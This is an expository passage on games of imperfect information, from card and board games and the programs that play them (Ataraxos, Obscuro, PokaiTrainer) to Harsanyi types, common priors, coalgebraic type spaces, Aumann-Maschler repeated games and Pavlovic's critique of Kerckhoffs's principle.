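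A bridge deal can occur in 52!/(13!)⁴ ways, or about 5.4 × 10²⁸. A player who sees only his own hand has to consider about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ deals of the other three hands. After the first lead, the declarer can see 27 cards, and there are only 5,200,300 ways to divide the other 25 between the defenders. The bidding and the lead make some of these much more likely than others.

*Dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, also has partners who cannot see each other's cards. One player, the landlord, starts with a larger hand and plays against two peasants. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of deals at more than 3 × 10²⁴. The paper's program, Ataraxos, played 10,000 deals against PerfectDou, previously the strongest program, then replayed them with the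 roles exchanged. Ataraxos won by an average of 0.199 ± 0.015 points. The two peasants made their decisions separately, so neither could use the other's private cards.

### Battleship and Mastermind

In Mastermind, one player chooses a secret code and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the codemaker says how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour in the wrong place. In Battleship, each player hides a fleet and tries to locate the other's. In both games, the secret stays fixed while the guesser's list of possibilities shrinks.

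With six colours and four places, Mastermind has 6⁴ = 1,296 codes. If the first guess is red, red, blue, blue and nothing matches, the code can contain only the other four colours, so 4⁴ = 256 codes remain. The computer scientist Donald Knuth showed in 1977 that five guesses are always enough.

Battleship has many more private positions. On a 10 × 10 grid, ships of lengths 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 can be placed in 120, 140, 160, 160 and 180 ways respectively. Multiplying these gives about 77 billion fleets, but some have overlapping ships, so the true number is smaller. Kubicek and colleagues' successful Battleship program therefore generates likely fleets instead of listing them all.

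Reif and Peterson class both games as *blindfold* games, in which the players on one team never see any component of the position that an opponent changes. This makes the games easier to analyse. For a single guesser, their algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the space the game uses, while their method for other two-player games needs doubly exponential time.

The definition fits a game's secrets better than the answers players receive about them. In Mastermind, if the codemaker puts the answer on the board, the guesser sees something an opponent has changed, so the game is no longer a blindfold game. If the answer instead appears as part of the guesser's own move, the game violates Axiom A2, as we saw with Battleship. Taken literally, the definition therefore describes a guesser who gets no answers and plans a fixed list of guesses, whereas a real Mastermind player chooses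 each guess based on the earlier answers.

### Stratego

Stratego is a war game on a 10 × 10 board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, six Bombs and soldiers of various ranks. Both players can see where every piece stands, but each sees the types of only their own pieces. If a piece moves onto an enemy's square, the players reveal the two pieces and at least one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

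In Stratego, a move changes the mover's private position because a piece of hidden type now stands on a different square. The move also gives the opponent information about that type. A piece that moves cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and a piece that moves more than one square must be a Scout.

A battle cannot be modelled as a single response, because the result depends on both players' private positions. The modeller can divide it into steps that each use only one player's information. The attacker names the target, both players announce the types of their pieces, and each removes his own piece if it has lost. The extra steps give the players no new choices, because the rules determine everything after the first step.

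Stratego also has no deal. The players choose their starting positions, so the probability of each arrangement depends on their strategies. A player who always puts his Flag in the same corner and surrounds it with Bombs lets his opponent reliably guess where it is before the first move.

In Stratego, each player starts with 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ private positions. For both players together, the number is about 2 × 10⁶⁶. Hold'em has an enormous game tree but only 1,326 private hands, so a program can store a probability for each. A program cannot do this for every Stratego arrangement, and Sokota and colleagues identify this as the reason the methods that succeeded in poker do not carry over.

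Ataraxos instead uses a neural network that predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from the public play. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, and adjusts its strategy for the current decision. This search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218. The rating was 2148 when the program inferred the hidden pieces as though the opponent moved at random, so the network's predictions seem to have helped, although the intervals around 2148 and 2218 overlap slightly.

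In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran of the game calls the best player ever. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The games ran over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for weaknesses. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost two.

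The previous leading program, Google DeepMind's DeepNash, won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, though Sokota and colleagues note that most of the best players had already left the website where it played. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer. It did not search during play. Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training cost at least $3 million, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos.

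A version of Ataraxos was also trained for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces. Without search, it won a 50-game series against each of the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The closest series was against Niemeijer, whom it beat by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, with five draws.

### Fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, a player sees his own pieces and every square they can legally move to. A bishop's move can therefore reveal one diagonal and hide another, and an opposing piece can block the view. If an enemy piece is directly in front of a pawn, the player knows that a piece is there but not which kind. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king.

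The 64 squares cannot simply serve as components in Reif and Peterson's model, because its viewing rights are fixed and no square is permanently visible or hidden. An observation model is more suitable because it can compute each player's view from the whole board after every move. A single rule for the whole game also handles captures, which remove a piece belonging to the player who did not move.

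The starting position is public, so all uncertainty comes from moves that a player has not fully seen. Zhang and Sandholm show how large it can become. Suppose the pawns are locked together in the middle of the board, and each side rearranges its other eight pieces on its first three ranks. These ranks have 24 squares, 12 of each colour. The two bishops stand on different colours, which gives 12 × 12 possibilities, and the other six pieces occupy some of the remaining 22 squares. The two knights are interchangeable, and so are the two rooks, so the number of arrangements is

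12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17)/4 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁹.

This is the number of positions in one information set, and the number of different histories that lead to them would be larger. Such extreme cases almost never occur in practice, because players try to find out where the opponent's pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro had to consider 17,264 positions on average.

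Obscuro beat the player then ranked first on chess.com 16 to 4 over 20 games. The games took place over two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 games against weaker players. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer in these matches.

Obscuro has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict every move would effectively be playing ordinary chess. It also bluffs. In one game, it captured with an undefended bishop because the opponent could not see whether White's queen protected it. But too much randomness is harmful after only a few seconds of calculation, when some of the moves the program is still considering may be mistakes. Obscuro therefore chooses among at most three moves, and scored 70.2% in 1,000 games against a version without this limit.

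### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in ascending order. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a hint about the teammate's cards, discards a card, or tries to add one to a stack. A perfect score is 25.

Pavlovic's states contain what a player may observe. In a two-player card game where each player sees the other's hand but not their own, A's private position would therefore have to be B's hand, and B's would have to be A's. When B plays a card, he changes A's private position, which B's response cannot do in this model. Treating B's own hand as his private position does not solve the problem, because his response could then depend on cards he cannot see.

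The modeller should instead store all hands in the joint position and specify separately who sees what. Reif and Peterson's components can express this kind of visibility, but Axiom A1 forbids a player from changing a component he cannot see, which a Hanabi player does whenever he plays a card. The modeller can solve this by letting the player name a place in his hand, such as "my leftmost card", and having a teammate who sees the card carry out the move. A chance move then deals the replacement card, which everyone except its new owner sees.

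The five-player version has more than 5 × 10²⁷ deals. Sokota and colleagues also trained Ataraxos for Hanabi, and report results from 10,000 games for each number of players:

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58.1% |

These are the best results so far for each number of players. Every player in these teams was a copy of Ataraxos and searched before each move, so the players all interpreted hints the same way. The scores do not measure how well the program would do with a human partner who interprets hints differently.

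### Pokémon with one side's secrets exposed

In competitive Pokémon doubles, each player brings a team of six creatures, secretly chooses four for the battle and starts with two of them. Both players then choose their moves at the same time. Under the tournament rules known as "open team sheets", the opponent can see each creature's abilities, moves and equipment, but not its exact statistics or which creatures are in reserve.

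*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that solves a small game at each decision. A player's private position includes which four of six creatures they chose. There are 15 possible choices, and at most six remain possible once the first two creatures appear. The private position also includes each creature's hidden statistics, which can have around 10⁷ combinations. The number of moves adds further difficulty, because a turn has about 10,000 combinations of both players' choices, each with hundreds of possible random results.

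The program keeps probabilities for the opponent's possible reserves and for a short list of likely statistics. After each turn, it raises the probability of combinations of statistics that explain the damage and the order of moves. But it treats its own reserves and statistics as known to the opponent, so it needs only one strategy for itself instead of one for every private position it might have been in. It still calculates a separate strategy for each possible set of opposing reserves.

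The simplification is cautious, because giving the opponent more information can never make the game easier for the program. However, it prevents the program from planning to exploit what the opponent does not know, for example by bluffing about its reserves.

In Kuhn poker, a player who plans as though her opponent could see her card can double her expected loss. Suppose A plans this way against B. She never bluffs with the jack, because B would always call. With the queen, she passes and then calls a bet two thirds of the time, and with the king she bets. If B cannot actually see her card but knows her strategy, his best replies leave her with average gains of −1, −⅓ and 1 for the jack, queen and king, or −1/9 per hand. In equilibrium, the king earns her 7/6 on average and she loses only 1/18 per hand. The whole difference comes from the king, because B can safely fold the queen when A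 bets if she never bluffs.

The loss in Pokémon may be proportionally smaller, since open team sheets already make much of each team public. Yu tested the program's strategy against an opponent that knew both the strategy and the true hidden information. This opponent won 49.6% of its games. It won 83.6% against a version of the program that used a different search method, although the two versions were about equally strong when they played each other.

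PokaiTrainer also won 89 of 150 best-of-three matches against people on the website Pokémon Showdown, who were not told that they were facing a program. Its rating usually stayed between 1350 and 1400, while its opponents averaged about 1320. Its rating peaked at 1492, which briefly put the program among the top 500 players.

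## When the payoffs are hidden too

Payoffs are public if each player, on seeing every private position, could work out what every outcome is worth to the other. Kuhn poker meets this test, since anyone who could see all the cards would know what each way of playing the hand is worth to both players. In the carpet shop, the buyer could search every drawer and still not know the lowest price the seller would accept, so the seller's payoffs are hidden.

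Card games can fail this test too. Suppose B is nearly out of money, so losing two units is as bad for him as losing three would normally be. He holds the queen and A bets. If *r* is the probability that A has the jack, calling is worth 2*r* − 3(1 − *r*) = 5*r* − 3 to him and folding is worth −1, so he should call only if *r* is greater than ⅖. With ordinary payoffs, the threshold was ¼. A can now bluff with two jacks for every three kings, twice as many as in the ordinary game's equilibrium, without giving him a reason to call. She can't work out how often to bluff unless she knows about his finances.

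An opponent's play may also show that the assumption is false. If B folds the king to a bet, he loses one unit although calling was certain to win two, so no belief about A's card can explain the fold. He may have made a mistake, or somebody may have paid him to lose. Folding the queen is much weaker evidence, because many beliefs about A's card would justify it.

### Types and beliefs about beliefs

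Harsanyi lists three things that players may not know about the rules: what physical outcome a combination of strategies produces, how much a player values an outcome, and which strategies a player has. He reduces all three to ignorance of payoffs. For example, an army may not know how many guns the enemy has. It can treat this as not knowing whether the enemy is able to fire a thousand guns. Or it can assume that the enemy is always able to, but that the payoff for doing so may be so low that he never would.

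Hidden payoffs lead to the endless series of expectations about expectations described at the beginning. Each level is a probability distribution over the possible distributions at the level below. With *n* players who know their own payoffs, each player needs *n* − 1 first-level expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-level ones.

It is tempting to stop after a few levels, but a famous example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows why this can go wrong. Manea (2016), in lecture notes from MIT also called *Bayesian Games*, presents it with the following numbers. Two players each decide whether to join a project. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only the first player sees which. Staying out pays 0, and joining pays:

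| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Good conditions** | ⅖ | −⅗ |
| **Bad conditions** | −⅖ | −7/5 |

If conditions are good, the first player's computer e-mails the second player's. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has probability ½ of getting lost.

If the second player receives nothing, either conditions are bad (probability ½) or the first e-mail got lost (probability ¼). Bad conditions therefore have probability ⅔, and the first player stays out when she sees them. Even in good conditions, joining is worthwhile only if the other player stays out with probability less than ⅖, so the second player stays out too. If the first player has sent an e-mail and received no confirmation, the probability that her e-mail got lost is again ⅔. The second player stays out if it did, so she stays out as well.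 The same argument applies after any number of messages, so the players never join, even when both know that conditions are good, both know that both know, and so on for a hundred levels. If good conditions were common knowledge, joining together would be an equilibrium.

Harsanyi solved this by putting everything that distinguishes one possible version of a player from another into the player's *type*, including his payoffs and his beliefs about the other players' types. Because those types also include beliefs, a short list of types can describe an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

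### Turning preferences into positions

Harsanyi then converts the game into one with a chance move at the start. This move draws all the players' types from a joint probability distribution that everybody knows, the *common prior*, and each player sees only his own type. A public function gives each player's payoff for every combination of types and moves. The players still don't know each other's preferences, but they now know all the rules and are missing only part of the result of a chance move, so the game has become one of imperfect information.

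In the arena, a player's type becomes part of his private position. The payoffs depend on the joint position as well as the moves, as they do in the showdown in Kuhn poker.

Harsanyi's own example is a price war between two companies that do not know each other's costs. Two random events determine the companies' costs and finances, and two more determine how much each company learns about its rival. Each company knows its own costs and what it has learned, but not how much its rival knows.

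Garrido-Merchán gives a smaller example with two types. An entrant, who is strong or weak, decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent does not know the entrant's type and has to fight or accommodate him if he enters. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong entrant enters** | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| **Weak entrant enters** | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
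| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

Suppose the entrant is strong with probability 0.6. The strong type always enters, because it gains whether the incumbent fights or accommodates. If the weak type enters too, fighting gives the incumbent 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average and accommodating gives 1, so the incumbent accommodates. The weak type therefore gains 2 by entering, because the incumbent may be facing a strong entrant. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both types to enter and the incumbent to accommodate.

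If both types enter, the incumbent prefers to fight when the probability of a strong entrant is below ⅓. But then the weak type would stay out, and the incumbent would do better to accommodate the strong type. So below ⅓ the players have to randomise. For example, if a fifth of potential entrants are strong, the weak type enters half the time, so a third of those who enter are strong and the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and accommodating. The incumbent fights half the time, which makes the weak type indifferent between entering and staying out.

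A modeller who is unsure of the prior can use such thresholds. Any probability between 0.4 and 0.9 gives the same strategies in this game, so a more precise estimate would make no difference.

### Where the prior comes from

The conversion assumes that the list of types is complete, that every player knows his own type, and that each player's beliefs about the others are conditional probabilities from one common prior. In a card game, the common prior describes an actual shuffle, but no comparable random draw determined how much the seller likes his carpet. Manea notes that there is often no stage before the players learn their types, and that they simply start with beliefs.

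Those beliefs may not fit any common prior. Suppose the incumbent has bought a report on whether the entrant is strong. The incumbent thinks the report is right with probability ⅔, whatever it says. The entrant thinks it is right with probability ½, whatever his own type. Each knows the other's opinion. A common prior would have to give the report a ⅔ probability of being right, to match the average of the incumbent's beliefs, and also a ½ probability, to match the average of the entrant's. Garrido-Merchán cites the general result, Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that players with a common prior cannot have different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge.

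Suppose the entrant pays the incumbent 5 when the report is right, and the incumbent pays the entrant 7 when it is wrong. Because they disagree, each expects to gain 1 on average. The bet is zero-sum in money, but the players' expected gains add up to 2, so the guarantees of methods for zero-sum games no longer hold.

Harsanyi replies that we can often treat a player's probabilities as estimates of real frequencies. Players whose estimates differ have then usually seen different evidence, which the modeller can add to their types. For example, if the incumbent has read the research firm's earlier reports, the incumbent's type should include that knowledge, and the entrant should take it into account. Harsanyi also extends his theory to beliefs that remain inconsistent.

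The reply is convincing when the players come from a large population that somebody has observed. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* considers auctions and negotiations with private valuations, and estimates the prior from records that show both sides' private information. For two rivals who meet once, a common prior is a convenience that the modeller can do without, because Manea's definition of equilibrium only requires each type to choose a best response given its own beliefs. Such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many types and moves and the players may randomise, but it may not exist with very large sets of types, as *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) points out.

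### Pavlovic's equations for hidden payoffs

Pavlovic tries to fit Harsanyi's types into the arena directly, without a chance move. Let *R* be the set of payoff matrices a player may have, and let Δ*X* be the set of probability distributions over a set *X* that give positive probability to only finitely many elements. His equations are

S_A = *R* + ΔS_B

S_B = *R* + ΔS_A,

where + is the disjoint union, which means that an element of S_A comes from *either* *R* *or* ΔS_B. He then says that resolving these definitions gives

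S_A = S_B = *R* × Δ*R* × Δ²*R* × …

An element of this product is an infinite list: A's matrix, her belief about B's matrix, her belief about his belief about her matrix, and so on.

The step does not follow, because it fails when only one payoff matrix is possible. In that case there is only one distribution over *R*, only one distribution over that, and so on, so the product has one element. But under the first pair of equations, S_A contains both the matrix and the belief that B's state is the matrix, so it has at least two states. S_B also has at least two states, and there are infinitely many distributions over two states, so S_A is infinite.

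The disjoint union is also the wrong starting point. It describes a player who has either a payoff matrix or a belief, whereas a player with hidden preferences needs both. The equations should therefore be

S_A = *R* × ΔS_B

S_B = *R* × ΔS_A.

Even these do not unfold into Pavlovic's product, because its separate levels leave out how the opponent's payoffs and beliefs are related. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and equally likely to be confident or doubtful that she will give way. B resists only if he is both strong and confident, so he resists half the time if the strong type is the confident one, and never if the weak type is. A's beliefs about B's strength and about his confidence, taken separately, are the same in both cases, so Pavlovic's product represents both cases the same way. For this reason, *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025)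 defines second-order beliefs as joint beliefs about the state of nature and other people's first-order beliefs.

The corrected equations need a different kind of solution. Pavlovic calls his definitions inductive, which suggests building the sets up starting from empty sets. With a product, both sets would stay empty, because there are no probability distributions over an empty set. The disjoint union avoids this by supplying the matrices first, which is perhaps why he chose it.

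The alternative is to begin with any sets of types T_A and T_B, and give each type a payoff matrix and a probability distribution over the *other player's* types. Mathematicians call such a structure a *coalgebra*. A coalgebra is *final* if every other coalgebra of the same kind maps into it in exactly one way. A final coalgebra therefore contains every possible type once. By Lambek's lemma, it also satisfies its defining equation, up to relabelling. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) applies this lemma to models of belief.

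*Harsanyi Type Spaces and Final Coalgebras Constructed from Satisfied Theories* (Moss and Viglizzo, 2005) identifies the space of all Harsanyi types with a final coalgebra. It proves that a final coalgebra exists for any equations built from fixed spaces, products, disjoint unions and Δ, where Δ now includes all probability measures, not just those with finitely many possibilities. The corrected equations therefore have the solution Pavlovic needs. His original equations also have a solution, but each of its elements is still either a matrix or a belief.

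Moss and Viglizzo describe each type by the statements about beliefs that are true of it, such as "A thinks it at least 70% likely that B is strong". Listing beliefs level by level is less reliable because a consistent list may not describe any type, as Heifetz and Samet (1996) note in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*. It works if the unknown payoffs form a well-behaved space, such as the real numbers, and the players have common knowledge that no level contradicts another.

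A modeller rarely needs the space of all types for an actual game. The entry game has three types: strong entrant, weak entrant and incumbent. Each has a row or table of payoffs and a belief about the other player, and all the higher levels of belief follow from these.

The modeller still has to choose the types carefully, because even a complete series of beliefs may not determine the equilibria. In another of Manea's examples, it is common knowledge that conditions are equally likely to be *x* or *y*. Player 1 gets 0.6 for a safe move. A risky move gives her 1 if player 2 chooses left under *x* or right under *y*, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 always gets 0. If nobody has any further information, the risky move is worth only ½, so player 1 should play safe. Now suppose each player also sees a signal that says nothing about the conditions alone but is informative when combined with the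 other's. If player 2 chooses left or right according to his signal, the risky move succeeds with probability ⅔ after one of player 1's signals, so she should choose it after that signal. The game now has a new equilibrium, although it is still common knowledge that both players think *x* has probability ½.

### When one player knows which matrix applies

Between public and hidden payoffs lies a case that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied in the 1960s. Both players know the list of possible payoff matrices, but only one of them knows which matrix is in force. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe the theory and give an algorithm for it. Their first example has two matrices, each with probability ½. The numbers are the row player's gains, and the column player loses the same amounts:

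| | Matrix 1: left | Matrix 1: right | Matrix 2: left | Matrix 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row player knows the matrix. In a single round, she should play up in matrix 1 and down in matrix 2. If the column player chooses left with probability *q*, she gets *q* in matrix 1 and 1 − *q* in matrix 2, so her average gain is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½,

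whatever *q* is. She cannot guarantee more, because a column player who mixes evenly holds her to ½ in each matrix. One round is therefore worth ½.

Now suppose they play the same matrix repeatedly, seeing each other's moves but not the payoffs. If the row player keeps using her information, her first move reveals the matrix. After seeing "up", the column player chooses right forever, and the row player never gains anything again.

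She does better by ignoring what she knows. The players are then in effect playing the average of the two matrices, which pays ½ for up and left, ½ for down and right, and 0 otherwise. If she chooses up or down with equal probability, she gets an average of ¼ per round against either column.

To see why she can't do better in the long run, let *p* be the column player's current probability for matrix 1. If the row player's moves reveal nothing, they face the average matrix

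| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | *p* | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 − *p* |

She makes the column player indifferent by playing up with probability 1 − *p*, so this game is worth *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at ¼ when *p* = ½. She can gain more in a round only if her move depends on the matrix, and a column player who knows her strategy then learns something about the matrix from her move. Because *p* always stays between 0 and 1, she can reveal a substantial amount in only a small share of a long series of rounds. The extra gains therefore disappear from the average, leaving ¼.

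Even partial use of her information lowers her payoffs in later rounds. Suppose that in the first round she plays up with probability ¾ in matrix 1 and ¼ in matrix 2. She gets ⅜ in that round, ⅛ more than if she ignored her information. But the column player's probability for matrix 1 then moves to ¾ or ¼, and if she reveals nothing more, each later round is worth only 3/16, a loss of 1/16 per round that cancels her gain after two more rounds. If the players know when the series will end, she can hide her information until the last round and use it then. Over ten rounds this guarantees her 9 × ¼ + ½ = 2.75, or 0.275 per round.

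Revealing information is sometimes better than keeping it secret. If both 1s are replaced by −1, she can play down in matrix 1 and up in matrix 2, which reveals which matrix they are in but loses her nothing. Gilpin and Sandholm also give a game in which full secrecy and full disclosure are both worth 0 in the long run, but a signal that is right three times in four is worth 1. Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all these cases. If we graph the value of the average game for every *p* and stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph, the string's height at the initial probability is the long-run value of the repeated game.

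The theorem requires one player to know the matrix and the other to have no private information. If each knows something the other does not, the infinitely repeated game may have no value.

### Are a defender's methods secret too?

Pavlovic wrote his equations as part of his argument against Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only the defender's keys are secret. He thinks both sides' methods are also partly hidden, so his formal security games replace payoff matrices with response strategies. The defender wants to keep his state within a set of safe states, and each player has beliefs about the other's secrets and responses. The equations again use a disjoint union where they should use a product.

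According to Pavlovic, Kerckhoffs's principle has lasted because a disguised program, unlike an encrypted message, has to run, and running it gives clues to how it works. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that some programs reveal their code however they are disguised. DVD copy protection is a practical example. Every disc had to carry its own key, so the system depended on hiding where the key was, and programmers eventually worked this out. The principle is also a cautious way to model an opponent, because a defence that works against a fully informed attacker also works against a less informed one, as in Pokémon with one side's secrets exposed.

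But Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the attacker knows about the defender. Pavlovic objects that standard definitions of security let the attacker probe the system without letting the defender learn anything about the attacker. He illustrates the disadvantage to the defender with a game in which two players push against each other's borders with equal forces. Each player can see the other's next move only in areas enclosed by his own territory. A defender who keeps a compact, round territory sees almost nothing, while the attacker surrounds him and pushes where the defender is weakest. If the defender instead gives up some ground as bait, the attacker moves into view, and the defender can learn his habits and eventually contain him. Security researchers have similarly lured malicious programs into isolated computers.

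The defender wins this game because the attacker takes every bait, an assumption Pavlovic acknowledges is too simple. Aumann and Maschler's example suggests that an attacker who knows the defender is studying him should sometimes pass up an easy gain to avoid revealing his methods. Pavlovic answers that an attacker cannot steal anything without eventually coming into view. That is true, but the attacker may need to do so only once, like the row player who waits for the last round.

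Pavlovic's second argument is that an attack can be easy to carry out but hard to invent. He imagines a system that nobody could break without also finding a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, so such an attack may well exist, but mathematicians had failed to prove it when he wrote. He proposes measuring this difficulty by the time needed to derive the attack from a description of the system, using the shortest program that can do so. He leaves open how to build practical systems on this idea.

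Kerckhoffs's principle is still the safer rule for a designer, because nobody can be sure how long a method will stay secret. Pavlovic's case is stronger for a defender who already has a system and wants to know who is attacking it. Harsanyi's conversion can help this defender with attackers whose goals and tools he can list, even if he does not know which one he faces, but not with an attack that nobody on his side has imagined, because that attack has no prior probability.
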